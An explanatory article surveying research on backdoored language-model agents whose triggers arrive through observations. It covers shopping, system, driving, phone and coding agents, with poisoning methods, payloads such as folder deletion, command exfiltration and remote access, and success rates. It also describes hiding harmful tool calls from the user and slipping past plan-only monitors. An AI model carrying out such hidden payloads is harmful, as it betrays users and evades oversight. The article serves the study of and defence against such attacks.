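# Backdoors in language model agents triggered by what the agent observes

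## How a language model agent can carry a backdoor

A language model agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing actions and reading their results. Coding agents edit files and run tests, shopping agents search sites and place orders, and office agents read and answer mail. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has put into a model and that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a particular string, object or date. Researchers call the hidden behaviour the payload. A chatbot's payload is text, while an agent's can be an action, such as making a purchase, deleting a folder or sending a private file to a stranger's server. Because an agent keeps reading while it works, the trigger can reach it through a web page or file that its user never sees.

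The first experiments on such backdoors, in 2024, used models that are now long out of date. Researchers have since put backdoors into recent coding models, and have planted them through the raw web text that models learn from before they are made into agents.

### One task, step by step

The software around the model, called the harness, gives it tools and context and carries out its actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's own computer. The harness combines the user's request, a list of tools and a few facts about the machine into a prompt, which it sends to the model. The model then outputs either a tool call, such as one to list the files in a folder, or a final message to the user, which ends the loop. After a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries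 the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

An observation is anything the environment returns, such as a web page, a file's text or a tool's output. A trajectory is the full record of a task, with its request, thoughts, actions and observations in order. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so an observation and any trigger in it stay in the model's input at every later step, until the conversation grows too long and the harness replaces it with a shorter version.

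The thought is the reasoning text that the model writes before it acts. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) made it part of a loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, a little reasoning between actions raised the success rate ten percentage points above the previous best. Much of the early work on agent backdoors used both the ReAct loop and WebShop.

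A user might ask an agent for grey sneakers in size 42 for under 80 dollars. The model's first thought is that it should search for grey sneakers, and its first action is that search. The harness returns a page of ten products, which is the first observation. In its second thought, the model compares the products and chooses a pair with the right colour and price. Its second action is to open that pair's page, which lists the sizes and is the second observation. The model then picks size 42, places the order and writes the user a short message.

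Someone can train a hidden preference for one brand into the model. *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) used Adidas. Given the same request, the backdoored model starts with the same thought and search as before. If the results contain no Adidas sneakers, it also continues as before. If they do, its second thought changes, and it buys the Adidas pair without considering whether another is cheaper or fits the request better. The user still gets sneakers and a polite message, so they would have to compare the order with the other nine products to notice anything. Even then, they would probably not suspect sabotage, because a preference for a well-known brand seems ordinary.

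### The formal description

Yang and colleagues write the loop as two formulas. Let $q$ be the user's request, $ta_i$ the thought and action at step $i$ taken together, and $o_i$ the observation that follows. Then

$$ta_i \sim \pi_\theta(ta_i \mid q,\ ta_{<i},\ o_{<i}), \qquad o_i = O(ta_i)$$

The symbol $\pi_\theta$ denotes a probability distribution over the model's possible next thoughts and actions, $\theta$ the model's weights, and the subscript $<i$ all steps before step $i$. The environment $O$ takes an action and returns a result. The model draws each thought and action from a distribution that depends on the request and everything that has happened since. The last pair, $ta_N$, contains the final answer.

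The model conditions its next action on both the user's request and its earlier observations. Real systems label text by its origin, and Codex gives some labels priority over others, but the model learns to respect those labels through the same weights that an attacker alters. Training can therefore, in principle, make a search result trigger any behavior that the user's words could trigger.

To build the backdoor, the attacker changes $\theta$ and leaves the rest alone. The attacker prepares trajectories in which the agent behaves normally up to step $j$ and misbehaves from step $j+1$ on, mixes them with ordinary ones, and fine-tunes the model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. For each poisoned trajectory the training pushes up this product:

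$$\prod_{i=1}^{j} \pi_\theta(ta_i \mid q, ta_{<i}, o_{<i}) \;\cdot\; \pi_\theta(\widehat{ta}_{j+1} \mid q, ta_{<j+1}, o_{<j+1}) \;\cdot \prod_{i=j+2}^{N} \pi_\theta(\widehat{ta}_i \mid \text{all before step } i)$$

The hats mark altered steps. The left-hand factor keeps the start of the task normal, the middle one ties the first bad step to what the model has just read, and the right-hand one keeps the agent on the bad course afterwards. Observations appear only as conditions. The attacker does not train the environment and does not need to, because the agent's altered actions lead to later observations that differ from the normal ones.

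Yang and colleagues distinguish three forms of attack. In a Query-Attack, the trigger is in the user's request. The word "sneakers" might make the agent search for Adidas from the start, or a request to delete one file might lead the agent, after a few normal steps, to delete every file in the folder. In an Observation-Attack, the trigger is in something the environment returns rather than in the request, as in the shopping example. In a Thought-Attack, the backdoor corrupts the steps that lead to the final answer, but the answer stays correct. An agent might translate a text correctly but always use a particular translation service, whose owner can then read the text.

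An observation trigger can take effect only after the first step. At step one there are no earlier actions or observations, so the distribution reduces to $\pi_\theta(ta_1 \mid q)$, and a clean $q$ does not contain the trigger. The agent has to act once and receive an observation before the trigger can be in its input, so $j$ is at least 1 in the formula, whereas a trigger in the request also allows $j = 0$. A test that sends the model requests and reads only its first replies therefore cannot find the backdoor, however many requests it sends.

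The formula does not fully fit current software, though. Before the first step, Codex gives the model the name of its working folder and the user's command shell, neither of which the user typed. Some of the triggers in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) are fields of this kind, such as the user's location or network address, in the fixed instructions at the top of the prompt. Such a trigger can act at the first step without any input from the user. It is part of neither the request nor the observations, so the 2024 classification does not cover it.

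The three forms also overlap. Two are defined by where the trigger is and the third by what the payload leaves intact, so one backdoor can combine an observation trigger with a correct final answer. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. The user of a coding agent asks for a list of leftover to-do notes in the code. A search result contains the trigger, the model issues a harmful tool call alongside its ordinary ones, the harness carries out both, and the closing message mentions only the to-do notes. Despite the overlap, *AGENTQ* (2026) and *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) still use this scheme, sorting earlier work by whether the trigger enters through the query, the observation or the reasoning.

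### Who sets the backdoor off

*BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes active from passive attacks. In an active attack, which is the natural way to picture older language model backdoors, the attacker plants the backdoor and later types the secret phrase. In a passive attack, the attacker has no access to the running agent and hides the trigger in its surroundings, for instance in a web page button that is invisible to human visitors. The victim's agent then comes across the trigger while doing an ordinary task.

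The attacker may not know who the victim is. Syros and colleagues assume an attacker who publishes a checkpoint, a saved set of model weights that others can download and run, and has no control over it afterwards. This attacker cannot choose who installs the model, which harness it runs in, or what users ask it to do. The backdoor has to stay inactive during ordinary use and still work when the trigger appears.

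Someone other than the backdoor's maker can also place the trigger. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, describes a fictional company where, months after one actor spreads a dormant rule, another puts the activating words into a routine email about a technical incident. Nobody has to place a trigger like "Adidas sneakers are among the results". The shop lists its stock, and a customer looking for shoes sets off the backdoor without knowing it exists. According to Yang and colleagues, the main social difference from chatbot backdoors is that ordinary users trigger the backdoor for the attacker's benefit.

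### Why this is not prompt injection

In a prompt injection, text in an observation gives instructions to an unaltered model. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the usual case, in which an agent working on a user's legitimate task consults an outside source that contains instructions. The agent follows them, although the source has no authority to direct it. Because the model is unaltered, the attack depends entirely on the text, which must both state what the agent is to do and persuade the model to do it.

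A backdoored agent already has the malicious behaviour in its weights, so the text that triggers it only has to be something the model recognises, such as a brand name or a row of odd punctuation marks. A person or filter that checks this text for suspicious instructions will find none.

Some writers treat backdoor attacks and indirect prompt injection as the same thing. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) introduces backdoor attacks on agents as "also referred to as indirect prompt injection attacks". The two are easy to confuse because in both cases an agent reads a page and then does something harmful. A practical way to tell them apart is to show the same text to an unaltered model. An injection may well work on that model too, whereas a trigger may do nothing without the matching implant, as Matsuoka points out. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining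 Poisoning*. They gave their triggered prompts to models trained without poisoned data, and those models never produced the payload.

Without such a comparison, harm after a bad observation is weak evidence of a backdoor, because it also happens often with unaltered agents. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) hid data-stealing code in copies of real software projects and set coding agents to work there. With Codex running an unaltered GPT-5.4, the stolen secret reached the researchers' stand-in server in 45.5% of runs when the task was to run the project's tests and 8.6% when it was to fix a bug. Much of this is not strictly prompt injection either, because an agent asked to run tests will execute a poisoned test file without being persuaded to.

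An attacker can also combine a backdoor with prompt injection. *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025) studies a model trained to obey any instruction placed next to a trigger. The attack worked in tests with injected instructions for phishing or advertising, and when the researchers injected simple questions instead, the model answered them almost every time. Because the instruction comes from the injected text rather than from training, the attacker can choose the payload after the model is in use.

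Matsuoka distinguishes three places where an agent can carry a dormant rule: the model's weights, the agent's stored memory, and the plug-ins and settings of the harness. Rules in all three can leave the same trace of tool calls, but each has to be removed where it is stored. Replacing the model with a clean copy, for example, does not fix a poisoned memory.

### Rare strings and ordinary text

Triggers differ in whether the attacker has to plant them. Hu and colleagues compare two kinds. Their rare string is a run of unusual punctuation marks that does not occur in normal writing, so the attacker must get it onto a page or into a message that the agent will read. Their ordinary string is any file path containing the name of a particular company. Such paths already exist on that company's machines, so the attacker need not do anything once the model is in use.

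Dates and places can also be triggers. *Model-as-a-Trojan* describes an experiment by Pallakonda and colleagues in which agents behaved correctly until the computer's clock reached a chosen year. Matsuoka adds three more kinds of trigger: combinations of two or three technical terms, the presence of a certain tool, and conditions that build up over several turns of a conversation. Some of these triggers depend on the surrounding system as much as on any single text, so good behavior in a chat window is weak evidence of how the same model will behave inside a harness.

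Both kinds of trigger have drawbacks for the attacker. A rare string lets the attacker control when the attack happens and almost never appears by accident, but the attacker needs a way to deliver it, and a defender who knows what to look for can search for it. Ordinary text, such as a file path or brand name, appears without the attacker's help and is hard to filter out because the agent needs it to do its work. However, the attacker can't control when it appears, and the backdoor may fire on text that only resembles the trigger. When Yang and colleagues tested models whose trigger was the word "sneakers" on 200 requests without that word, the models bought the target brand in up to 1% of cases, and every one of those requests was about shoes.

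"Ordinary" describes the text, not how it arrives. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, the file path was part of the user's request, while the rare string came in an attached log excerpt, ticket or chat message, so only the rare string resembles an observation trigger. A difference in success between the two may therefore come from the kind of string, its position, or the fact that only the path was relevant to the task.

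### What the studies measure

The attack success rate is, broadly, the share of triggered trials in which the payload appears, though the exact definition varies between studies. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tests a defence and uses the term for how often malicious behaviour escapes detection.

| Study | What counts as a success | Trials |
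|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Thoughts and actions show the trained behaviour | 100 shopping requests; for observation triggers, only those whose normal results include the target brand |
| Wang and colleagues | The agent performs the attacker's operation | Test tasks with the trigger, averaged over five runs |
| Syros and colleagues | The model issues the payload, and it runs and has its intended effect | Coding tasks in which the agent meets the trigger |
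| Hu and colleagues | The payload command appears in at least one of 32 attempts | About 1,000 prompts for each trigger |
| Li and colleagues | Malicious behaviour goes undetected | Test tasks with the trigger, under a defence |

An agent can issue a payload without achieving its effect. In one condition of the *Kerkoporta* experiments, the model issued the harmful call in 41.3% of trials, but it often garbled the call, and the attack worked in 32.7% of trials.

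A success rate also needs a baseline, because a clean model sometimes shows the target behaviour by chance. In the observation tests of Yang and colleagues, a model trained without poisoned examples did so in 9% of cases. They also trained a second clean model on 50 extra harmless trajectories, for the same requests as the 50 poisoned ones, to separate the effect of the poison from that of more data. This model showed the target behaviour in 7% of cases.

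All these attack success rates assume that the agent encounters the trigger, because the test designers either put it where the agent will read it or exclude cases in which it would not appear. Outside the laboratory, the chance of harm is roughly the chance that the agent reads the trigger, times the attack success rate, times the chance that the harness allows the action. For example, a backdoored agent cannot delete files if it lacks permission to do so. Most studies measure only the attack success rate.

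The false-trigger rate is the share of trials without the trigger in which the payload appears anyway. A good control changes as little as possible. Hu and colleagues kept the task and the attached text and replaced only the trigger with a neutral identifier. Small tests can miss a low false-trigger rate. A model with a rate of 1.5% still has about a one-in-twenty chance of producing no false triggers in 200 trials.

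Performance on clean tasks shows whether the implant has otherwise damaged the model, which might put users off or make them suspicious. Wang and colleagues measure the share of steps that are correct, excluding the attacker's own, and Syros and colleagues compare scores on standard coding tests before and after the poisoning. An unchanged score does not show that a model is free of backdoors, because a competent attacker would aim to leave the score unchanged.

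The poison rate, the amount of poisoned data relative to the training data, is the figure most likely to mislead when comparing studies. Yang and colleagues describe the same 50 poisoned trajectories as 2.6% of all their training data and as 12.5% of the shopping part. Syros and colleagues report poisoned examples as a percentage of clean ones, then add a matching harmless example for each poisoned one, so their "50%" is a quarter of the final mixture. Hu and colleagues use a percentage of all the text used to train a model from scratch, where 0.1% is a great many documents.

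### Repeated exposure

An attacker who needs only one success can live with a low rate. If the payload appears with probability $p$ in each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it appears at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A payload that appears in 1% of attempts has a $1 - 0.99^{32} \approx 27.5\%$ chance of appearing at least once in 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues use 32 attempts for their headline figures, reasoning that a deployed agent encounters the trigger over many turns and many users.

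Their own results show that repeated attempts at one prompt are far from independent. In their largest model, with the rare string, the payload appeared in 1.8% of single attempts on average. If attempts were independent, the payload would appear at least once in 32 attempts about 44% of the time, but the measured figure was 10.5%. Differences between the three training runs in the average do not explain the gap, because the run with the highest single-attempt rate, 4.0%, would have reached about 73% under independence, and no run exceeded 20.0%. The successes are concentrated in a few prompts that trigger the backdoor repeatedly, while most prompts never trigger it.

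The relevant figure depends on how users are exposed. For one user who repeats one task, 10.5% is the better guide. If 32 users each try a different, unrelated task once, the bunching of hits within a prompt no longer lowers the risk. For a model with a single-attempt rate of 1.8%, the chance that at least one of those users is hit goes back up to about 44%.

The risk of a misfire also grows with the number of tasks, and each misfire gives someone a chance to notice the backdoor. Hu and colleagues found the payload in at most 0.06% of attempts on prompts without the trigger. At that upper limit, a thousand independent clean tasks would produce at least one misfire about 45% of the time.

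## Early fine-tuning experiments on shopping, system, screen and driving agents

Most of the 2024 experiments used language models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, and the tasks were short. They showed that a modest amount of fine-tuning can make an agent take a chosen action when it reads a trigger during a task. In 2025 and 2026, researchers extended the method to agents that operate phones and computers from screenshots.

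### A brand preference in a shopping agent

Yang and colleagues ran their Adidas experiment on a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Their clean training set had 1,866 trajectories for six kinds of task, including 351 shopping trips. To make the poisoned trajectories, they had GPT-4 shop for sneakers with a preference for Adidas, and kept the trips in which it showed that preference and bought a reasonably suitable product. They then trained models with different numbers of poisoned examples and tested each on 100 requests for sneakers.

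| Poisoned examples | Success, trigger in the request | Success, trigger in the search results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 7–9% |
| 5 | 37% | 17% |
| 10 | 51% | 48% |
| 20 | 73% | 49% |
| 30 | 83% | 50% |
| 40 | 100% | 78% |
| 50 | 100% | 78% |

The 78% is about 71 percentage points above the rate for the clean model that received 50 extra harmless examples, and 69 above the rate for the ordinary clean model. Clean models never showed the behaviour when the trigger was in the request, so the net effect there is 100 points. The gap between the two trigger positions is therefore closer to 30 points than to the 22 suggested by the raw rates. With five examples, the observation trigger is only 8 to 10 points above the baseline, a difference that a test of 100 requests can barely distinguish from chance.

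The baseline is probably lower than it would be in ordinary shopping. Yang and colleagues say they picked test requests for which clean models would not choose the Adidas sneakers in the results. Clean models still chose them in 7 to 9% of cases, perhaps because a model's choices vary from run to run. On unselected requests, Adidas would more often be the best match, so the backdoor would change fewer purchases.

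Yang and colleagues infer from the lower success rates that it is harder to make a model notice and respond to a trigger in an observation, but they do not propose a mechanism. One plausible reason is that a brand name is harder to pick out among everything else on a page of ten products.

They do offer an explanation for a second finding, that observation triggers disturb the agent's other work less. A request trigger of this kind changes the agent's first thought and search. Training that alters the first steps for sneaker requests may also alter them for other requests, and every later step builds on the first. An observation trigger leaves the first step normal, so the agent starts other tasks in the right direction.

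This account is sensible, but there is little evidence for it. With 50 poisoned examples, the observation-trigger model did better than the request-trigger model on two of the five non-shopping tasks, equally well on one and slightly worse on two. The largest difference was on questions about a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, where the observation-trigger model scored 17.6 and the request-trigger model scored 12.2. The clean model scored 18.0, but adding 50 harmless examples also lowered that score by 3 to 4 points.

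The two attacks also differ in more than the trigger's position. The request-trigger agent adds the brand name to its first search and then chooses among Adidas products, so it is very likely to buy Adidas. The observation-trigger agent has to pick Adidas from a page of mixed brands. When Yang and colleagues widened the trigger from sneakers to shirts, boots and other goods, the rates were much closer, at 68% for the request trigger and 61% for the observation trigger. They attribute the overall drop to clean training examples that mention similar goods but end with another brand.

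Adding about 3,800 general chat examples diluted the poison from 2.6% to 0.9% of all training data. The request trigger still worked in 99% of cases, but the observation trigger's success rate fell to 64%. Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the extra data barely affects the attack is true of the request trigger but doubtful for the observation trigger.

It is also unclear whether the observation-trigger model learned to prefer Adidas whenever the brand appears, or only when the user has also asked for sneakers. Every poisoned request and every triggered test in the main experiment was about sneakers. A test with requests for bags or jackets could have distinguished the two possibilities, but Yang and colleagues counted unwanted Adidas purchases on other requests only for the request-trigger models.

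WebShop scores each purchase by how well it fits the request, which gives a measure of the harm to the user. On the sneaker requests, the average score fell from 64 with the clean model to 40 with 50 poisoned examples, although 50 harmless examples also lowered it, to 55. The poisoned agent completed 89% of the tasks, slightly more than the clean one, so users still got their orders about as reliably as before.

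### Triggers in commands, web pages and products

The BadAgent experiments by Wang and colleagues used payloads that do more obvious damage. They poisoned three models, one based on ChatGLM3 with 6 billion parameters and two on Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion, and gave them three tasks. The system agent carried out commands on a Linux computer. It had an active trigger, a few words that the attacker added to the command, which made it download and run a malicious program. The other two agents had passive triggers. The web navigation agent clicked a hidden button in a page's code, and the shopping agent bought a particular product that the attacker had listed.

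Attack success rates were 85 to 100% for the system agent, 91 to 100% for web navigation and 94 to 100% for shopping. The models never produced the payloads before poisoning, and the poisoned models never produced them on clean test tasks. Researchers have since retried the method on newer models.

In these experiments, triggers in observations were no harder to learn than the trigger in the command. Wang and colleagues used two fine-tuning methods that train only a small set of added weights. With one method and a poison rate of 20%, the ChatGLM3 agent acted on the trigger in the system command in 35% of cases, compared with 86% for the planted product and 91% for the hidden button. With the other method, the rate was 100% for all three triggers.

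This does not refute Yang and colleagues, because the tasks differ in other ways. A hidden button is distinctive, and the payload is just to click it. The system agent has to write a harmful command, and the Adidas agent has to notice a common brand name. How distinctive the trigger is and how hard the payload is to produce may matter as much as whether the trigger comes from the user or the environment.

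The poison rate for the main results is uncertain. Wang and colleagues say they poisoned half of the training data, but their main figures for ChatGLM3 are identical to those they list elsewhere under a rate of 100%. The tests were also small. They set aside a tenth of each dataset for testing, and the system agent's success rates all move in steps of five points, which suggests about 20 cases. An agent that never misfires in 20 clean cases could still have a true false-trigger rate of up to about 14%.

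The backdoor was also not always well hidden. On triggered system tasks, the poisoned models got 37% to 69% of their other steps right, compared with 61% to 72% on clean tasks, so an administrator might well notice that the job had gone wrong, even without knowing why.

### Scenes on the road and in the home

A trigger can also be a physical situation. Jiao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Google's PaLM 2 to make decisions for cars and a household robot. In one driving test, the trigger was a grey trash bin in the road ahead, and the payload was to accelerate. To set off the backdoor, an attacker would only have to put a bin on the road. The driving model chose an action from GPT-4's written descriptions of the images, not from the images themselves.

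Scene triggers are harder to make precise than rare strings, which are either present or absent, because a scene with a grey bin resembles many scenes without one. In a first attempt with GPT-3.5, the backdoor worked in 94% of triggered scenes but also fired in 96% of near misses, scenes that differed from the trigger in some detail. When Jiao and colleagues added near misses with correct decisions to the training data, the false alarm rate fell to 10%, but the success rate fell to 18%.

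They solved this by training the model to reason in two formats. When the description contains the bin, the model first states that the scene falls under an invented rule about bins, then reasons towards accelerating. In a near miss, it states that the rule does not apply and reasons normally. With this addition, the success rate recovered to 78% and the false alarm rate stayed at 12%. The drawback for the attacker is that anyone who reads the reasoning text can see the backdoor.

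| Model | Highway success | Highway false alarms | Street success | Street false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 13% | 78% | 12% |
| Llama 2 | 74% | 23% | 86% | 16% |
| PaLM 2 | 100% | 42% | 36% | 2% |

Jiao and colleagues put the success rate of scene triggers above 65%, but this overlooks the 36% rate for PaLM 2 on street scenes. PaLM 2 shows the trade-off between false alarms and missed triggers most clearly, because its backdoor fired too readily in one test and too rarely in the other. The false alarms all came from scenes that nearly matched the trigger, so the false alarm rate should be lower in ordinary driving.

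The scene backdoor also made the models drive worse. On the highway test, models with clean fine-tuning chose the right lane in 99 to 100% of cases, and the backdoored ones in 78 to 94%. The backdoored models still did better than the original models without fine-tuning, which a buyer might compare them with.

In the robot experiment, a simulated household robot put a knife on a bed in 85% of the cases where the trigger, a task involving the kitchen, was present. This trigger was far too common for a real attack. Six of the ten standard test tasks involve the kitchen, so Jiao and colleagues had to create a separate test set to measure normal performance. It was also not strictly an observation trigger, because the model reacts to its own plan before it receives any sensor data. In their example, the robot writes an ordinary plan for putting a dish in the sink, notes that the plan included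 a walk to the kitchen, and adds the steps with the knife.

In a third experiment, the trigger reached the model through a database. Some driving systems look up similar past situations and add them to the prompt. Jiao and colleagues put trigger words into a few otherwise accurate database entries, so that the words would reach the model only when the car met a similar scene. On the street scenes, the system retrieved a poisoned entry in 35.5% of cases, and the model then misbehaved every time. On the highway, where the entries described a very specific scene with a red car and flashing hazard lights, the attack worked in 95 to 100% of cases. Most of the difference came from how often the system retrieved a poisoned entry.

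### Phone and computer screens

Screen agents do receive images, in the form of screenshots, and their actions include taps at certain coordinates. The screenshots give an attacker new places to put a trigger, including product photos, profile pictures and notifications.

In *VisualTrap*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked visual grounding, the step that turns a plan such as "click the search box" into a position on the screen. The trigger was a small patch of visual noise, which can be too faint for a person to see. The poisoned model returned the position of the patch, whatever the plan named. The attacker can therefore choose the payload after the model is in use, by putting the patch on whichever button they want the agent to press. In one example, an agent looking for a laptop on eBay should have ignored a cookie notice, but it clicked "Accept All" because the patch was on that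 button.

Ye and colleagues poisoned the 2- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL, an open model that reads images. On a standard grounding test, both poisoned versions returned the position of the patch in about 94% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% for clean versions. They also paired the poisoned models with an unaltered GPT-4o, which did the planning. The attack still worked in 82 to 88% of web tasks, so a clean and more capable planner gave little protection. Because the plan itself is correct, a monitor that checks only the plan would not detect the attack.

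The attacker still has to get the patch onto the victim's screen, and in *AgentRAE*, Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used notifications for this. An attacker who knows someone's phone number or email address can send a message or a friend request, and the phone then displays the app's icon. The poisoned agent links each icon to an action. One icon makes it report the task as complete, and another makes it tap a fixed point on the screen. Unlike the planted products and scenes, this trigger lets the attacker pick both the victim and the moment without access to the phone.

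Simple poisoning often failed because the icons are small and the notifications around them look alike. With three icons, it succeeded in 37–82% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Luo and colleagues therefore first trained the model to tell the icons apart internally and only then attached an action to each, which raised success to 90–96%. By comparison, prompt injections in notifications worked on unaltered agents in less than 3% of cases. The agents were small models with narrow training, so this low rate is weak evidence of how more capable agents respond to injections.

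The attack's main weakness is its false-trigger rate. In a test with up to nine icons, harmless notifications from other apps set off an action in 11 to 25% of cases. If each harmless notification carries an independent 11% risk, ten of them will cause at least one misfire about 69% of the time, although Luo and colleagues call the rate low. The test results also exclude genuine notifications from the trigger apps, which include TikTok, WeChat and Gmail. On many phones, those would set off the backdoor every day without any attacker.

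*Hidden Ghost Hand* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reduced such accidents by requiring two conditions at once. The user's request must be of a certain kind, such as changing a setting, and the task must have reached a certain state, which the model detects from the screen, its earlier actions or its progress. The agent then inserts one extra action, such as one that leaks private data, and continues the task. This is a mixed case rather than a pure observation trigger, because half of the trigger is in the request.

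Cheng and colleagues found that the payload appeared in at least 99.7% of triggered steps on both of their phone datasets. In their comparison with older methods, a trigger in the request alone also reached nearly 100%, but it reduced the share of clean-task steps with the right type of action from 97% to about 75%. With the combined trigger, that share stayed at 96%. They attribute this to a training technique that separates triggered from clean cases inside the model, but removing it hardly changed either the payload rate or the clean-task result. Most of the benefit probably came from how they chose and labelled the poisoned steps.

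The reported loss of about 1% on clean tasks holds for two of the three tests. In the third, where the agent received only the overall goal, the share of steps with the right type of action fell by three percentage points.

### Further training on clean data

People who download a model often fine-tune it for their own purposes. Several of these studies tested whether this fine-tuning removes a backdoor.

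| Study | Trigger | Success before | Success after clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Words in a system command | 95–100% | 90–100% |
| Wang and colleagues | Product in a shop | 92–100% | 92–97% |
| Jiao and colleagues | Words in a driving prompt | 100% | 58% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Request plus state of the phone task | 100% | 81% |
| Luo and colleagues | App icon in a notification | 90% | 86% |

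The backdoor survived training on clean examples in every case, though not equally well. It probably survived because clean examples do not contain the trigger, so the model never produces the payload during training and the training does not correct it. Any weakening is probably a side effect of changes to weights that the backdoor shares with normal behaviour. When Jiao and colleagues instead trained on triggered prompts with correct answers, the attack's success rate fell to zero, but a defender can do that only after finding the trigger.

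Wang and colleagues did not repeat the test for the hidden web button, and Jiao and colleagues did not run it on their scene triggers, so the table has no results for either. The amounts of clean data also differ, so the table cannot be used to rank the triggers by durability.

Ye and colleagues give the best evidence on where a durable backdoor sits in a model. Their models process images in one part and language in another. After they poisoned the whole model and then fine-tuned it on clean phone and web tasks, the agents still followed the patch in 73 to 98% of cases. When they poisoned only the language part, the rate in the smaller model was 9 to 53%. In a separate test, retraining on clean grounding data equal to 30% of the original training set cut the success rate of a backdoor in the language part from 80% to 40%. Even clean data equal to 50% of the training set had little effect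 on a backdoor in the image part.

### Weak agents and recorded tasks

Many of the agents in these experiments were barely competent. Yang and colleagues' clean Llama 2 model completed 11% of its system tasks and got fewer than 5% of its web navigation steps right. Luo and colleagues' clean phone agents finished between 0 and 12% of whole tasks. A backdoor that fires in 90% of cases in such an agent shows that the link between trigger and action is easy to train. The same rate may not apply to current models, which might learn the link from fewer examples or be more likely to detect that the action makes no sense.

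The payloads were also easy to produce, because an action for these models is a short piece of text, such as the name of a button, a pair of coordinates or the word "accelerate". Apart from the system agent, hardly any had to write a command that would fail if one character were wrong. The need for exact syntax can matter a lot, as the garbled calls in the later *Kerkoporta* experiments on coding agents show.

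The phone studies scored agents on recorded tasks. The researchers gave the model a stored screenshot and the history up to that point, then compared its next action with the expected one. Luo and colleagues describe an attacker who steers a phone through several actions with a series of notifications, but they measured the actions one at a time. Cheng and colleagues also tested the steps around the hidden action separately. Neither experiment shows that a live agent would carry out the payload, cope with whatever appeared on the screen next, and still finish the user's task.

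Finally, most of the tests were close to the training data. Yang and colleagues drew their training and test requests from the same mixture of real and machine-written ones, and Wang and colleagues split single datasets into training and test sets. Luo and colleagues tested more broadly. They reported attack success above 90% on apps and tasks that were absent from training, and 87 to 94% on other screen sizes, but their notifications always had the same layout. Ye and colleagues, who trained on phone and web screens, found the sharpest drop on desktop software, where attack success with GPT-4o as the planner was about 40%, compared with more than 80% on web tasks. They suspect the cause is the higher resolution of the desktop images, because the model shrinks large screenshots before reading them, which also shrinks the patch.

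## Fine-tuning experiments on coding agents that reason

The early experiments left open whether a backdoor would still work in an agent that reasons at length, has to write exact commands and works with unfamiliar material. Syros and colleagues tested this with *Kerkoporta*, a method for putting backdoors into coding agents by fine-tuning. On software projects that the model had not seen in training, the backdoor worked in most runs when poisoned examples made up a large part of the training data, but never when they made up a small part.

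### Models, training data and trigger

Syros and colleagues used the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, an open model that writes a chain of thought before it acts. Both run on ordinary hardware, which appeals to people who want a coding agent on their own machine, but they are far weaker than the models behind the leading commercial agents. Neither version was consistently easier to attack, so the results don't indicate whether bigger models would be more or less vulnerable.

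The older agents wrote their actions as plain text, in a format specific to one harness. Current harnesses give the model a list of tools and the exact inputs each tool accepts, and the model replies with a structured call. Many harnesses use similar formats, so a payload learned as a tool call can work in several of them, although a badly formed call fails.

The coding tasks for training came from a public collection that Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Tmax*. A much larger Qwen3.5 model solved them in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the trajectories of about 2,400 correct solutions became the clean training data. To make a poisoned example, Syros and colleagues inserted the trigger into a tool's output in one of these trajectories and added the payload at the next step. They also added reasoning text that mentions both. Without this text, the backdoor almost never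 worked on unfamiliar projects.

The trigger was always the same made-up word, so the experiments do not show whether ordinary text, such as a common file name, would work as well.

Training on poisoned examples alone can teach the model the wrong cue. It might learn that the payload follows any list of files, even one without the trigger. Syros and colleagues therefore paired each poisoned example with a clean copy of the same trajectory, in which the trigger is absent and the agent behaves normally. Jiao and colleagues had used inputs that nearly matched the trigger for a similar purpose in their driving experiments. Every *Kerkoporta* experiment includes the clean copies, so it is unclear how much they help.

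### Payloads that end the task and payloads that run beside it

Syros and colleagues tried three payloads. One deletes the project folder, another sends the attacker a copy of every command anyone later runs in the computer's terminal, and the third gives the attacker remote access to the machine.

Deleting the folder ends the task because the files the agent was working on no longer exist, so the poisoned examples for this payload stop soon after the deletion. The user will notice the missing files but may blame an ordinary mistake by the agent.

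The other two payloads run alongside the task. In the example of the user who asks for leftover to-do notes, the agent makes the harmful call and then keeps looking for the notes, because it was trained on poisoned examples that keep the rest of the original trajectory. The payload changes nothing that the task depends on, so the user gets the same list that a clean agent would have produced. The harmful call appears in the record of tool calls, but a user who reads only the final message will not see it.

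The design aims for this normal result, and Syros and colleagues illustrate it with an example. They did not report how often the agent still completed the user's task correctly after issuing the payload. But they ran live agents in sandboxes, a stricter test than the recorded tasks in the phone studies.

### How much poison the backdoor needs

Because Syros and colleagues measure the poison rate against the ordinary clean examples alone, it overstates the share of poison in the full training set. If $\rho$ is the poison rate and $c$ is the number of clean copies for each poisoned example, the poisoned share of the full set is

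$$\frac{\rho}{1 + (1 + c)\rho}$$

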